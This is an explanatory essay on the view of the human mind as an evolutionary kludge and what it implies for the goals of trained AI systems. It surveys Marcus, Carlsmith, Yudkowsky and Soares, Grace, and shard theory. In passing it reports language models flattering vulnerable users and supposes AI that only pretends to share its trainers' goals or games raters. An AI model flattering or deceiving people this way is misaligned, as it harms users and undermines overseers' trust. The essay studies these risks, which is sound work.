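# What the view of the human mind as an evolutionary kludge implies for the goals of AI systems

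## The mind as a kludge, and why it matters for AI

Engineers call a machine or program a kludge if it works but was clumsily patched together from ill-matched parts instead of designed afresh. Some cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use the word for the human mind too. On their account, the mind is a collection of quick rules, appetites and reasoning abilities that built up over hundreds of millions of years, with newer parts added on top of older ones and the whole never redesigned.

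Writers on artificial intelligence care about the kludge view because the human mind is the only known case of a blind process of small improvements producing a creature with general intelligence and its own goals. AI companies also build their systems through many small improvements, and nobody writes the resulting goals in by hand. The human case might therefore suggest what goals capable AI systems will have and how consistently they will pursue them. People who agree that the mind is a kludge have drawn opposite lessons from it.

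### Granholm's joke and Marcus's thesis

The best-known definition of "kludge" comes from "How to Design a Kludge", a mock guide for engineers by Jackson Granholm, printed in the computing magazine Datamation in February 1962. Granholm credited the definition to a made-up dictionary: "An ill-assorted collection of poorly-matching parts, forming a distressing whole." He advised making sure that the people who design the input and output devices have never met the people who design the main machine. In his account, a kludge still has to work, so an arithmetic unit that cannot do arithmetic does not qualify. He also considered a designer "so clever he outsmarts himself" essential to a kludge, but this does not apply to evolution, which has no designer.

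Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, applied the word to the mind in *Kluge: The Haphazard Construction of the Human Mind* (2008), using its other common spelling. In the summary of a talk from the same year, he called the mind "clumsy and inelegant, yet remarkably effective" (Marcus, 2008). He argued against evolutionary psychologists who saw the mind as a collection of superbly engineered designs, cognitive scientists who saw human thought as close to ideal reasoning about probabilities, and Noam Chomsky's suggestion that language is close to what a super-engineer would build. Marcus could grant that some parts of the mind work extremely well and still argue that good parts do not add up to a good whole.

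Marcus most stressed the mismatch between old reflexes and newer deliberation. In a newspaper review of the book, Michael Bowen quotes Marcus's observation that he can do something stupid while knowing it is stupid, from which Marcus concludes that "my brain is a patchwork of multiple systems working in conflict". Not everyone accepts this inference. The philosophical review *Disassembling the Mind?* (2010) praises the book's clarity but rejects its logic.

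### The climber on the lower peak

Marcus argues that evolution leaves a patchwork because it is path dependent. Earlier steps limit later ones, so evolution improves what exists and cannot start again. Jason Collins, in *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, explains this with the usual picture of a mountain range. Height stands for fitness, and each genetic change that spreads through a population is a step uphill. A climber who only steps upwards will stop at the first summit, even if there is a higher one across the valley. Every route to the higher summit begins by going down, which in biology means generations of animals that reproduce less well than their rivals.

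This picture is simplified. The essay *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* states more exactly that the climb ends when every neighbouring genetic sequence has lower fitness, and adds that random noise may sometimes carry a population through a narrow, shallow valley. Still, the human body shows the general constraint. In an interview with Emerj, Marcus gave the example of the spine, which had to be a small variation on the spines of animals that walked on all fours. Better designs for upright walking may exist, but evolution could not reach them from that starting point.

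Marcus made a related point about genes in *Gary Marcus, Kluge* (Edelstein, Umbaugh and Marcus, 2008), an online discussion with readers. He likened the genome to a programmer's library of subroutines, pieces of code that can be reused for different jobs. Genes that govern bone growth, for example, can help build many different bones. This reuse lets a few genetic changes have large effects. Marcus thought it also caused much of the mind's clumsiness, since new abilities have to be built from existing parts.

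Memory is one of Marcus's main examples. A computer gives each stored item an address and uses it to fetch the item, which Marcus calls "postal-code memory". People retrieve memories through cues such as a smell, a place or a word, which bring up whatever went with them before. Cues can be very fast. In an example Bowen retells, someone who sees claws and hears a growl is already running, while someone who waits for the stripes and whiskers before concluding "tiger" gets eaten. But cues can also bring up the wrong memory. Scientific American's *Present imperfect* reported a lecture in which Marcus explained that people often forget where they left the car in a car park they use frequently. Today's cues are nearly the same as yesterday's, so they bring up the wrong day. Marcus thought that addresses would have served people far better, but "evolution never discovered the right part of the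 mountain range". Collins replies that perfect storage would need more space and longer searches.

### What a taste for sugar involves

Arguments about the goals of minds and machines rely on a few terms that are easy to confuse. A single example, an appetite, is enough to show how they differ.

A heuristic is a quick rule that works well in the situations that shaped it and may fail outside them. "If it tastes sweet, eat it" is a good rule for an ape living among fruit trees. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, note that sweetness indicates calories and also safety, because sweet things are rarely poisonous. One exception is antifreeze, whose main ingredient, ethylene glycol, is sweet and toxic and accounts for a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

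The rule is backed by a drive, which is a push towards one kind of thing that can conflict with other pushes. Babies show pleasure at sweet tastes from birth. The drive also varies in strength with the state of the body. Reed and McDaniel report that people prefer sweeter things when less glucose is available in the blood. The drive competes with fullness, thirst and perhaps fear of the dentist.

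Sweetness is also a proxy, something a creature pursues because it went along with the real target during selection. The real target was inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Ancestors who sought out ripe fruit tended to leave more descendants, and those descendants inherited a liking for sweetness, not a wish for children or even for calories. Artificial sweeteners show the difference because, according to *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, they separate sweetness from the calories it used to predict reliably.

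A value is something an agent cares about and that influences its choices. The term is wider than "drive", since a person can value healthy teeth, a grandmother's cake recipe or a religious fast, and nobody is born with an appetite for any of those. Even with sugar, it is hard to tell how much of a value comes from inborn drives and how much from learning. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that mice with access to sugar and to an equally sweet calorie-free solution came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. When researchers silenced the nerve cells that relay the presence of sugar from the gut to the brain, the mice never formed that preference but were still attracted to sweetness. Conversely, *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* recounts that mice without sweet taste receptors can still develop a strong preference for sugar. At least in mice, then, the desire for sugar combines an inborn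 attraction and a learned preference that run on separate circuits.

Goal structure is how an agent's goals are organised. An agent may have one goal or many, its goals may be ranked or competing, and they may be separate from its skills or mixed with them. Two people can care about the same things, such as pudding and health, but differ in goal structure because one has decided which comes first and the other follows whichever desire is stronger at the time.

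### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a set of probabilities for what comes next. In the first stage of training, a program compares those probabilities with the text that followed and computes an error, $L$. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once by a small amount to reduce the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$. Here $w$ is the weights, $\nabla L(w)$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat this over trillions of words. In the second stage, the model writes answers or attempts tasks, and each attempt receives a score, or reward. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check such as whether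 a program runs. The weights are then adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one enters a goal at either stage. The network ends up with whatever internal mechanisms lowered the error or raised the score, and if it has come to pursue anything, what it pursues may be a proxy.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a distinction that much of the later argument depends on. He observes that people who discuss AI risk tend to imagine clean goal-directedness, in which a mind has a slot that holds the goal and an engine of knowledge and planning that pursues it. If the goal changes, the same engine smoothly serves the new one. In messy goal-directedness, goal-seeking behaviour emerges from "a tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires", and it is hard to tell where the goals stop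 and the beliefs and skills begin.

Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum, though he says he isn't fully clear about it, and suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle. People can reason out how to do an arbitrary task they have never done before, which looks fairly clean. They also reach into a biscuit jar as they pass it, without having thought about biscuits, which looks less clean. One of his examples shows values and skills mixing. Two equally able people apply for work on a factory farm. One loves the work, while the other is a soft-hearted animal advocate who plans to donate the wages to animal welfare. The advocate will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion will affect how they handle the cages.

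Carlsmith sees pressures in training towards both kinds. Having to cope with many different environments favours explicit planning, while having to be quick and efficient in a narrow range of them favours local rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts might fail in cryptocurrency trading. Since every real mind has limited resources and experience, he expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to stay messy to some extent. He does not find this reassuring in itself, because humans are messy and still seek power.

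### Four meanings of "robust"

Participants in this debate frequently discuss whether human values are "robust" or "fragile", but they often mean different things by these words. They use them in at least four senses, and sugar can illustrate them all.

Persistence is the survival of values under new conditions, and fidelity is their match with what selection favoured. The taste for sugar persists strongly but now has low fidelity. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes how this preference, which helped people when food was scarce, continues among refined sugar and processed food. It now leads people to overeat and contributes to obesity and diabetes.

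Error tolerance means that small changes to a value do little harm. Reed and McDaniel describe people who like a sugar solution less once it passes a certain strength, others for whom nothing is too sweet, and a rare few who taste no sweetness in table sugar at all. People across that range manage to feed themselves. For AI, the corresponding question is whether slightly wrong values would lead to a slightly worse world or a ruined one. Finally, repeatability means that the same process would produce the same values again. Sugar does well here too, since the ability to taste it evolved independently in vertebrates and in invertebrates such as insects, according to *Sweet Taste Signaling*.

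An optimist who judges an appetite by its persistence and a pessimist who judges it by its fidelity can therefore both be right. We also can't conclude anything about kindness or fairness from a good score for sugar, because those traits may have quite different histories.

### Four views and five questions

People have drawn four conclusions about AI from the view that the mind is a kludge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that human values are an accident that AI training will not repeat. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, they trace kindness to the way early humans may have used their own brains as templates for predicting one another. Proponents of shard theory, the view that a mind builds its values from rewards in particular contexts, reply that messy values are the normal product of learning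 from simple rewards, and that AI systems could acquire decent ones in a similar way. Other researchers expect capable systems to fail erratically rather than consistently pursue a single harmful goal. Still others propose copying the patchwork by giving AI systems several competing drives, so that no single goal can take over.

These camps disagree on five questions. Is the human brain really a patchwork, or does it only look like one when compared with an unrealistic ideal? Did the patchwork make human values robust or fragile, and in which sense? Does training a network resemble evolving a brain closely enough for one to predict the other? What do researchers find inside trained networks? And does a patchwork of goals last as an agent grows more capable, or does the agent make its goals more coherent? The last question matters most to those who expect erratic failures and to those who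 would build competing drives into AI, because both views depend on the patchwork lasting.

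## The view that human values are an accident AI will not repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares argue that selection for a single result can produce a mind that wants many other things, and that which things it wants depends on the accidents of its history. They say that gradient descent also selects for results without anyone choosing what the network will want, and that an AI's history is nothing like a primate's. They conclude that an AI would end up with its own mix of desires, and that a future steered by the wrong desires would contain almost nothing that people care about. Their forecast of disaster depends on that last step, which Katja Grace and Joe Carlsmith have both questioned.

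### Why evolution did not build a fitness-seeker

Yudkowsky set out the starting premise in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, yet it produced people who care about other things. People who cared only about fitness, he writes, would have sex only to reproduce, and eat only because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. They would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until they became a net burden on the family, and then kill themselves.

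In principle, a mind could have a single goal and hold as explicit knowledge everything that human drives hold implicitly. Some people object that a creature without a separate drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky replies that a creature will eat if it wants descendants and knows that starving prevents them. Similarly, a creature that seeks fitness doesn't need a separate drive for curiosity. It will explore for no particular reason if it knows that doing so tends to increase its fitness.

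But knowledge of inclusive fitness, a modern idea, came far too late. The idea is also subtle, because it concerns shared variation within a population, so a sister counts as one-half related even though chimpanzees share 95% of a person's genes. Animals had learned from rewards for millions of years before anyone could reason about it. Apples tasted good, and an animal only had to learn how to get more of them. It didn't have to work out that sugary food eaten in autumn becomes fat, which helps it survive the winter and mate in spring.

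By the time hominid brains could reason about consequences in general, the rewards were already in place, and hominids used the new ability to obtain them. Yudkowsky calls this a simple hack compared with rebuilding the system around fitness. Unlike a human programmer, evolution could not refactor the old code (restructure it without changing what it does). Because of this path dependence, the single criterion of fitness became "a thousand shards of desire".

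The order of events is the best-supported part of this account, since many animals learn from rewards and few plan far ahead. Yudkowsky judges that mutations could reach a hack much more easily than a rebuild, but he offers no measurement of this. He allows that a billion more years of selection might produce true fitness-seekers. He is glad that this hasn't happened yet, and he admits that evolution gave him the tastes by which he judges it.

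### The squirrel and the flatterer

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of squirrels to extend the argument to AI. Many ancestors of today's squirrels starved in winter. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the instinct became a compulsion. A squirrel hoards because it wants to, and needn't know that winter is coming or even that a buried nut is a future meal.

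A squirrel that planned for winter might do better, since it could choose hiding places that it would remember and that thieves would miss. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of their nuts. But planning takes a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive many winters without such a brain. Random variation was far more likely to produce a blind urge to hide nuts than the ability to plan.

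Yudkowsky and Soares claim that gradient descent also selects whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, whether or not the engineers had it in mind. For example, training often rewarded language models for flattering users. An AI that wanted to improve people's lives would praise them when praise helped and stop when it did harm, but some models kept flattering users who were at risk of psychosis. To Yudkowsky and Soares, this looks like a basic urge, similar to the urge to hoard. A model might also flatter because it has an accurate picture of what raters reward, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

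Their second argument does not depend on crude urges. Even if training could produce only far-sighted planners, the goal of helping people and the goal of getting people to say they were helped would fit the training data equally well. Raters would give both the same scores wherever they could not tell the difference.

This second argument is stronger than the one about the squirrel, because the ambiguity remains even for a system that has all the right concepts. A language model is trained on text about winter, nutrition and kindness before anyone rewards its answers, so it has the concepts the squirrel lacked. Critics give this and other reasons to doubt that evolution is a good guide to training. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call squirrel-like drives just one possible way for things to go wrong.

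Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that helpful behaviour by AI systems today does not reassure him, because he expects their goals to diverge from what they were trained for once they have new options. He compared this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which served people well until they invented Oreos and Doritos.

### Kindness from a shortcut

On this view, the proxies a mind acquires depend on which shortcuts were available when it needed them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses empathy as its main example. Early humans could tell who was a friend and who was about to betray them by running their own brains with the other person's beliefs and preferences. This simulation was not fully separated from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe.

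Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people began to model themselves only later, by using the same machinery on themselves. They present all this as a guess, and expect the real story to be more complicated and perhaps to begin long before primates.

Yudkowsky and Soares think timing also mattered. In their view, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill because these feelings evolved before people were clever enough to manage alliances by explicit reasoning. A species that was good at mathematics before it formed large groups might instead have evolved exact kinship instincts, with one level of care for a relative who shares 50% of its descent and another for one who shares 12.5%. Such a species might never be kind to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders.

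Culture added more accidents. They credit Christian universalism with helping to end most slavery, and they doubt that every path through history would have led people to the same principle. They also don't think engineers could simply raise an AI like a child, because the effect of an upbringing depends on the brain that receives it.

In a conversation published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky why AIs wouldn't come to hold moral prohibitions as their own, as most children do. Alexander wondered whether evolution prepares children to interpret reward and punishment morally, and whether researchers could find out what that preparation consists of. Yudkowsky answered that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at the same time, along with several other things. He added that even if one or three of them went as they do in children,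 that would not be enough to save us.

Gradient descent cannot use the empathy shortcut in the same way, because a network does not start with a human-like brain that could serve as a model of the people around it. It has no toes and feels no pain, so it has to learn about stubbed toes without experiencing them. This rules out one route to kindness, but there may be others. A language model learns to continue all sorts of human writing, including the words of kind people, and it might acquire something like their concern in the process.

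Yudkowsky answers that hope by contrasting beliefs with goals, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*. A false belief gets corrected because predictions based on it fail. If a model's goal fits every case in training but goes wrong elsewhere, no similar process corrects the goal, so the model could understand kindness well without being kind.

### Messy again, but differently

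Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI minds will be kludges, but different kludges from ours. Soares expects the first minds we build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" (quoted by Carlsmith), with no separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. How such a mind ends up behaving would depend on the details of how it resolves its internal tensions. Its contents would differ from ours because an AI has no primate brain and no tribe, and its training consists of artificial tasks and predicting text.

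A human trait can be very useful and still not reappear in AI. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood, but robot arms work with metal and electricity. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to curiosity. People look forward to the pleasure of finding out, and may feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. An AI could investigate things without feeling that pleasure or kinship. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the same point about survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so an AI that wants to fetch coffee could avoid trucks by reasoning, without a survival instinct.

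This does not quite fit the squirrel example. If training takes the easiest mechanism, an AI should often acquire crude urges even where reasoning would also work, and one of these could be an urge to explore. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that such an urge need not resemble human curiosity. Still, their argument supports the claim that AI motives will differ in detail from human ones better than it supports any particular list of motives that AIs will lack.

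Proponents of this view deny that human values are "robust" in two of the four senses, fidelity and repeatability. Neither failure is bad for humans, who are happy to value friendship instead of fitness. In AI, the danger of such failures depends on error tolerance.

### What is lost with boredom

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values leave little room for error, and that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in detail. He was responding to people who would gladly hand the galaxy to minds with strange interests. He also hopes for a strange future, but he thinks these people fail to notice how many of their own values they give the aliens they imagine, who still explore, enjoy things and choose freely.

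Yudkowsky makes his case by removing one component of human value at a time. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted human feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. If a mind placed no value on conscious experience, there might be real discoveries but nobody to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every one would be.

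The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares the fragility of human values to dialling nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they wanted. It distinguishes fragility from complexity, the thesis that a few simple rules cannot sum up human values. Something can be complex without being fragile, as with a photograph, which takes a lot of data to describe but is not harmed by a few wrong pixels.

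Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind would not necessarily develop human-like boredom, even though an agent that never tries anything new misses better options. His argument relies on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Suppose a diner in a town with fifty restaurants cares only about how good dinner is. At first, the diner benefits from trying new places. Once the diner has found an excellent restaurant and is unlikely to find a better one, the best plan is to eat there every night. Most people would get tired of it because they want novelty for its own sake, which efficient exploration does not require. If restaurants kept opening and closing, exploring would stay useful for longer, so the argument is strongest for a settled future in which one agent has already learned most of what it can use.

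### Leaving out the nose

Katja Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk) that all these examples leave out a component of human values entirely. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems that learn to generate faces almost never omit the nose. They can fail in other ways, and she once saw a generated face made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning could learn such things from large amounts of data.

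In a toy model, an AI that leaves out one human value loses far more than an AI that weighs the values slightly wrongly. Suppose that a world divides its resources between novelty, $x$, and comfort, $y$, so that $x + y = 1$, and that its true value is $xy$. Neither is worth anything without the other, and an even split is best, with a value of 0.25. An AI that leaves out novelty puts everything into comfort and achieves 0, as Yudkowsky fears. An AI that keeps both but weighs them slightly wrongly might maximise $x^{0.4}y^{0.6}$. It would choose $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.6$ and achieve 0.24, which is 96% of the best possible result.

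That favours Grace, but a goal can also be nearly right in familiar conditions and still have the wrong mathematical form. Suppose the AI maximises $0.49x + 0.51y$. Near an even split, this goal and the true one almost agree on what a little more novelty or comfort is worth. But the AI will put everything into comfort, because comfort always counts for slightly more, and the result again scores 0 on the true goal.

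Carlsmith discusses this kind of failure as "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it. In the extremal version, a slightly wrong goal correlates with the right one across ordinary situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range. The outcomes that score highest on the wrong goal may then be no better than random ones when judged by the right goal. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says that someone would need to explain when and why the two goals stop correlating.

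Soares made a related reply to Grace on Twitter, saying that he would be impressed when the most face-like image a system can find looks human. He has a point about classifiers, which judge whether a picture shows a face, because searching for the picture that scores highest tends to turn up noise and odd patterns. Face generators produce examples from the range of likely faces rather than searching for an extreme, so their faces look normal. Grace's analogy therefore suits an AI that imitates good behaviour, while Soares's suits one that searches hard for whatever scores best by its own goals.

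Grace treats the remaining problem as one of how close an AI's values are to human values, and nobody knows how close they need to be. Different people would probably hold somewhat different values even after long reflection, so human values cover a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, she argues, the result should be no worse on average than letting other humans decide the long-run future. She expects more data to bring AI systems' values closer to human ones, but a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share its trainers' goals could have almost any values.

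### Other people's values

Carlsmith argues that the differences between humans cause more trouble for the fragility argument. As he states it, extremal Goodhart applies to differences in values of any size, so it should apply between people. Some of his friends would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or wonderful experiences inside a machine, and Yudkowsky counts both futures as worthless. If these friends still felt the same after reflection, they would be, relative to Yudkowsky, "paperclippers", named after the stock example of an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would be paperclippers to each other. Someone could even distrust their own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and end up with slightly different values. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky's premises lead in this direction unless something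 else stops them, though he does not say that Yudkowsky believes this.

Carlsmith raises the same doubt about Soares's spaghetti-code argument. Human minds are also piles of kludges, and how people resolve their internal tensions also depends on small details. Carlsmith asks why reflection should lead humans somewhere good but lead an AI, trained to be nice in familiar human settings, somewhere terrible. Humans start closer to one another than to any AI. Reflection might bring them closer still, but Carlsmith regards that as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

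Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people's values differ and that knowledge would resolve only some disagreements. Legislators, for example, came to agree about leaded petrol once it was clear that it caused brain damage. But they think a supermajority of people would choose to prevent the death of all life on Earth, and that nobody has to settle moral philosophy before acting on that. This works as a reply about survival. It also implies that agents can differ in many values and still protect what matters most to one another, which makes the danger from AI a matter of degree, as Grace said.

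Carlsmith thinks that many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they had complete control, but he finds it more useful to think about the balance of power. People have never shared a single set of values, and checks and balances mean that they rarely have to find out what others would do with absolute power. A reader's comment under his essay applies this to population growth, which constantly adds people with different values. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even from a selfish standpoint, if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, but grants that AIs could be different if they were warlike or united against humans. Carlsmith is less reassured, because AI might upset the existing balance, and many powerful AIs with different worthless goals would still leave humans with little bargaining power.

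*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) responds to the book. Carlsmith agrees that alien motives are a problem in an AI that cares about long-term outcomes and pursues them extremely hard. In such a system, even small flaws in human-like motives could be dangerous. But he argues that developers don't need to build systems like that. An AI with strange motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, particularly at the intermediate levels of ability that he considers most important for using AI to make later AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, assume that companies will keep training bigger AIs until one is "smart and persistent", and they expect its messy goals to lead to a future with no room for people.

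## The view that messy values are learned from simple rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares trace kindness and curiosity to accidents in the evolution of primates. Proponents of shard theory agree that human values are messy, but they think most of the mess comes from learning. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out the theory in a 2022 essay. They deny that human values are "hack after evolutionary hack". In their account, evolution gave people a general way of learning and some fairly simple rewards, and each person's values then grew out of what was rewarding in their own life. If they are right, AI developers may not have to recreate primate evolution to get decent values, because they already choose how a network learns and what it is rewarded for.

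### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's most disputed assumption is that the fine wiring of the cortex is close to random at birth. The cortex is the outer layer of the brain and does much of the perceiving and planning. In their view, the genome lays out its regions and affects how they learn, but does not specify knowledge of language or a desire for ice cream. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Pope said that genes do specify some behaviours, such as keeping the heart beating and probably pulling a hand away from something painful. He also thinks that infants are born with a tendency to look at faces, which affects what they learn about.

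Pope and Turner also assume that the brain learns by prediction. It constantly predicts what it will sense next, over the coming second or much longer periods, and adjusts itself when it is wrong. This is called self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from later sensory input rather than from a teacher. The brain gradually builds a world model, or knowledge of what leads to what. The first stage of training a language model is similar, but uses text instead of sights and sounds.

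The last assumption is that the brain uses reinforcement learning. Simple innate circuits release a reward when they detect something like sugar or a smiling face, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it. Deciding which thoughts and actions to strengthen is called credit assignment. Things that regularly come before a reward also become rewarding. If a trainer always makes a certain sound before giving a dog a treat, the dog will eventually find the sound rewarding.

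Pope told Filan that researchers can predict activity in the brain's language areas from the activity inside a language model processing the same text, which he offered as evidence that brains and neural networks learn alike. Predictions based on an untrained network are much less accurate. This suggests that brains and trained language models represent language in similar ways, but it does not show that they would acquire values in similar ways.

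### A baby and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby has only reflexes, such as grabbing things and putting them in its mouth. One day it happens to grab a juice pouch and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens whatever was active in the baby's brain at the time, roughly "if the pouch is in front of me, reach for it", and this becomes a heuristic.

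Next time the pouch is behind the baby, so reaching forward doesn't work. The baby turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, and the reward strengthens the turning too. Meanwhile, learning by prediction has taught the baby that objects still exist when they are out of sight and that juice comes from the kitchen. Once the baby uses this knowledge to get juice, the reward also strengthens the habit of using it. Eventually the baby can imagine a route to the kitchen and follow it. The reflex has grown into a set of influences on the baby's decisions, all related to juice. Pope and Turner call such a set a shard, and a person has many.

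When several shards are active, they "bid" for and against the plans that the person is considering. Pope and Turner gave no equation for this, but a simple one captures the idea:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_i a_i(c)\,v_i(p)$$

$a_i(c)$ is how strongly situation $c$ activates shard $i$, and $v_i(p)$ is how much plan $p$ would bring about what that shard favours, according to the world model. Suppose a child thinks of sneaking into the kitchen for juice, which would annoy a parent. The child's juice shard has a strength of 3 when the pouch is in sight and 1 when it isn't, while the shard for getting on with the parent always has a strength of 2. Sneaking scores $3 - 2 = 1$ with the pouch in sight and $1 - 2 = -1$ without it, so the child goes only after seeing the pouch. With the pouch in sight, asking first scores 3 if the child expects a yes, because it brings juice without annoying the parent.

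Something like this bidding may be very old. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how regions of a lamprey's brain specialise in single behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing. These regions send competing signals to a structure called the striatum, and the strongest signal determines what the lamprey does. A child, unlike a lamprey, can look for a plan that satisfies several shards.

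The baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward because it was thinking about pouches and kitchens when the reward arrived. It did not know that its brain contained a reward circuit, so credit assignment could not strengthen any thought about one. When the baby later makes plans, it looks for plans that end in juice. Pope told Filan that reward is "the chisel that shapes those values", and that the values do not aim at maximising reward.

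Adults know that their brains contain reward circuits, and some will want to stimulate them. But by the time they learn this, they already have shards for friends, work and children, which weigh against any plan that leaves those things out. This could help explain why many people say they would turn down a life of artificial bliss. AI systems may not develop in the same order, because a language model can read about reward and training before anyone rewards it for anything.

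### Kindness to people nearby

Shard theorists explain kindness the same way they explain the taste for juice. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice about the essay, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After this has happened many times, the person has a friendship shard.

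The theory also predicts that kindness will be strongest toward people we can see or hear. Children mostly get rewards for helping when the person they help is in front of them, so the shard comes to be triggered by seeing a face or hearing a cry. This would explain why people will jump into a pond to save a drowning child but ignore a letter about a child dying abroad, even if they believe that both lives matter equally. An evolutionary psychologist could predict the same thing, though, because our ancestors' relatives and allies lived close by, so the example gives little reason to prefer shard theory.

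Pope and Turner tested shard theory on a claim they had made up, because a theory that can explain any behaviour is of little use. The claim was that people surrounded by tall sunflowers become timid and are then easier to sell things to. To explain this, a shard theorist would need a history of rewards that linked sunflowers with giving in to other people. Most people have no such history, and if anything they have pleasant memories of sunflowers, so the theory doesn't explain the false claim, as one would hope. The test is weak, since Pope and Turner knew the answer in advance. One defender of the theory admitted that it rules out few values, because a suitable history of rewards could produce almost any of them, and thought that critics should test its assumptions about the brain instead.

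*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that shard theory's emphasis on context fits long-standing psychological research on conditioning, in which animals learn to associate events with rewards. It objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who reads that a factory mistreats its workers might stop wanting to buy its shoes from any shop, without having had a bad experience in one.

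### Can genes reach a learned idea?

Turner defended the assumption about the cortex by asking how genes could make people afraid of death. The genes would have to build a circuit that responds when a person thinks about death, and connect it to the right neurons. But people learn the concept of death, and it will not be stored in exactly the same neurons in everyone. Turner compared this to the problem facing an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer cannot write a program that finds the network's concept of a tree, because the concept doesn't exist yet and nobody knows where it will form.

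For the same reason, Turner doubted that genes could build circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, other people's status or cheating on a partner. He thought genes could build a detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward, because signals from the eye always arrive by the same nerves. He also pointed to people blind from birth, whose brain areas take on different jobs than in sighted people. A circuit built to detect the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in their brains, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

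Critics replied that genes don't need to specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a tree. Genes could encode a few compressed examples of what a tree looks like, and once the brain had developed, a circuit could find the neurons that responded most strongly to those examples.

An experiment on rats, which Pope described to Filan, shows that genes can solve at least one problem of this kind. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths. The rats hated it and kept away from the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that produced the bodily effects of severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it. Every reward they had received from the sprayer had been negative, so they can't have learned to go there from reward.

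Pope's explanation comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Genes cannot specify what a sprayer is, but they can build a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt. As the rat learns about its surroundings, this circuit becomes linked to everything the rat associates with salt, including the sprayer. When the body runs short of salt, another innate circuit makes all of those things attractive. Genes can therefore influence how an animal responds to a learned idea if that idea reliably accompanies a signal that innate circuits can detect. This explanation works well for salt but is harder to apply to death, because nobody learns about death by experiencing it.

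Turner has become less sure of his argument. In 2022 he gave a 3% to 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% after the discovery of gradient routing, a technique that can steer what a neural network learns into chosen parts of it. If engineers can choose roughly where a network stores something, evolution might have found a way to do the same in the brain.

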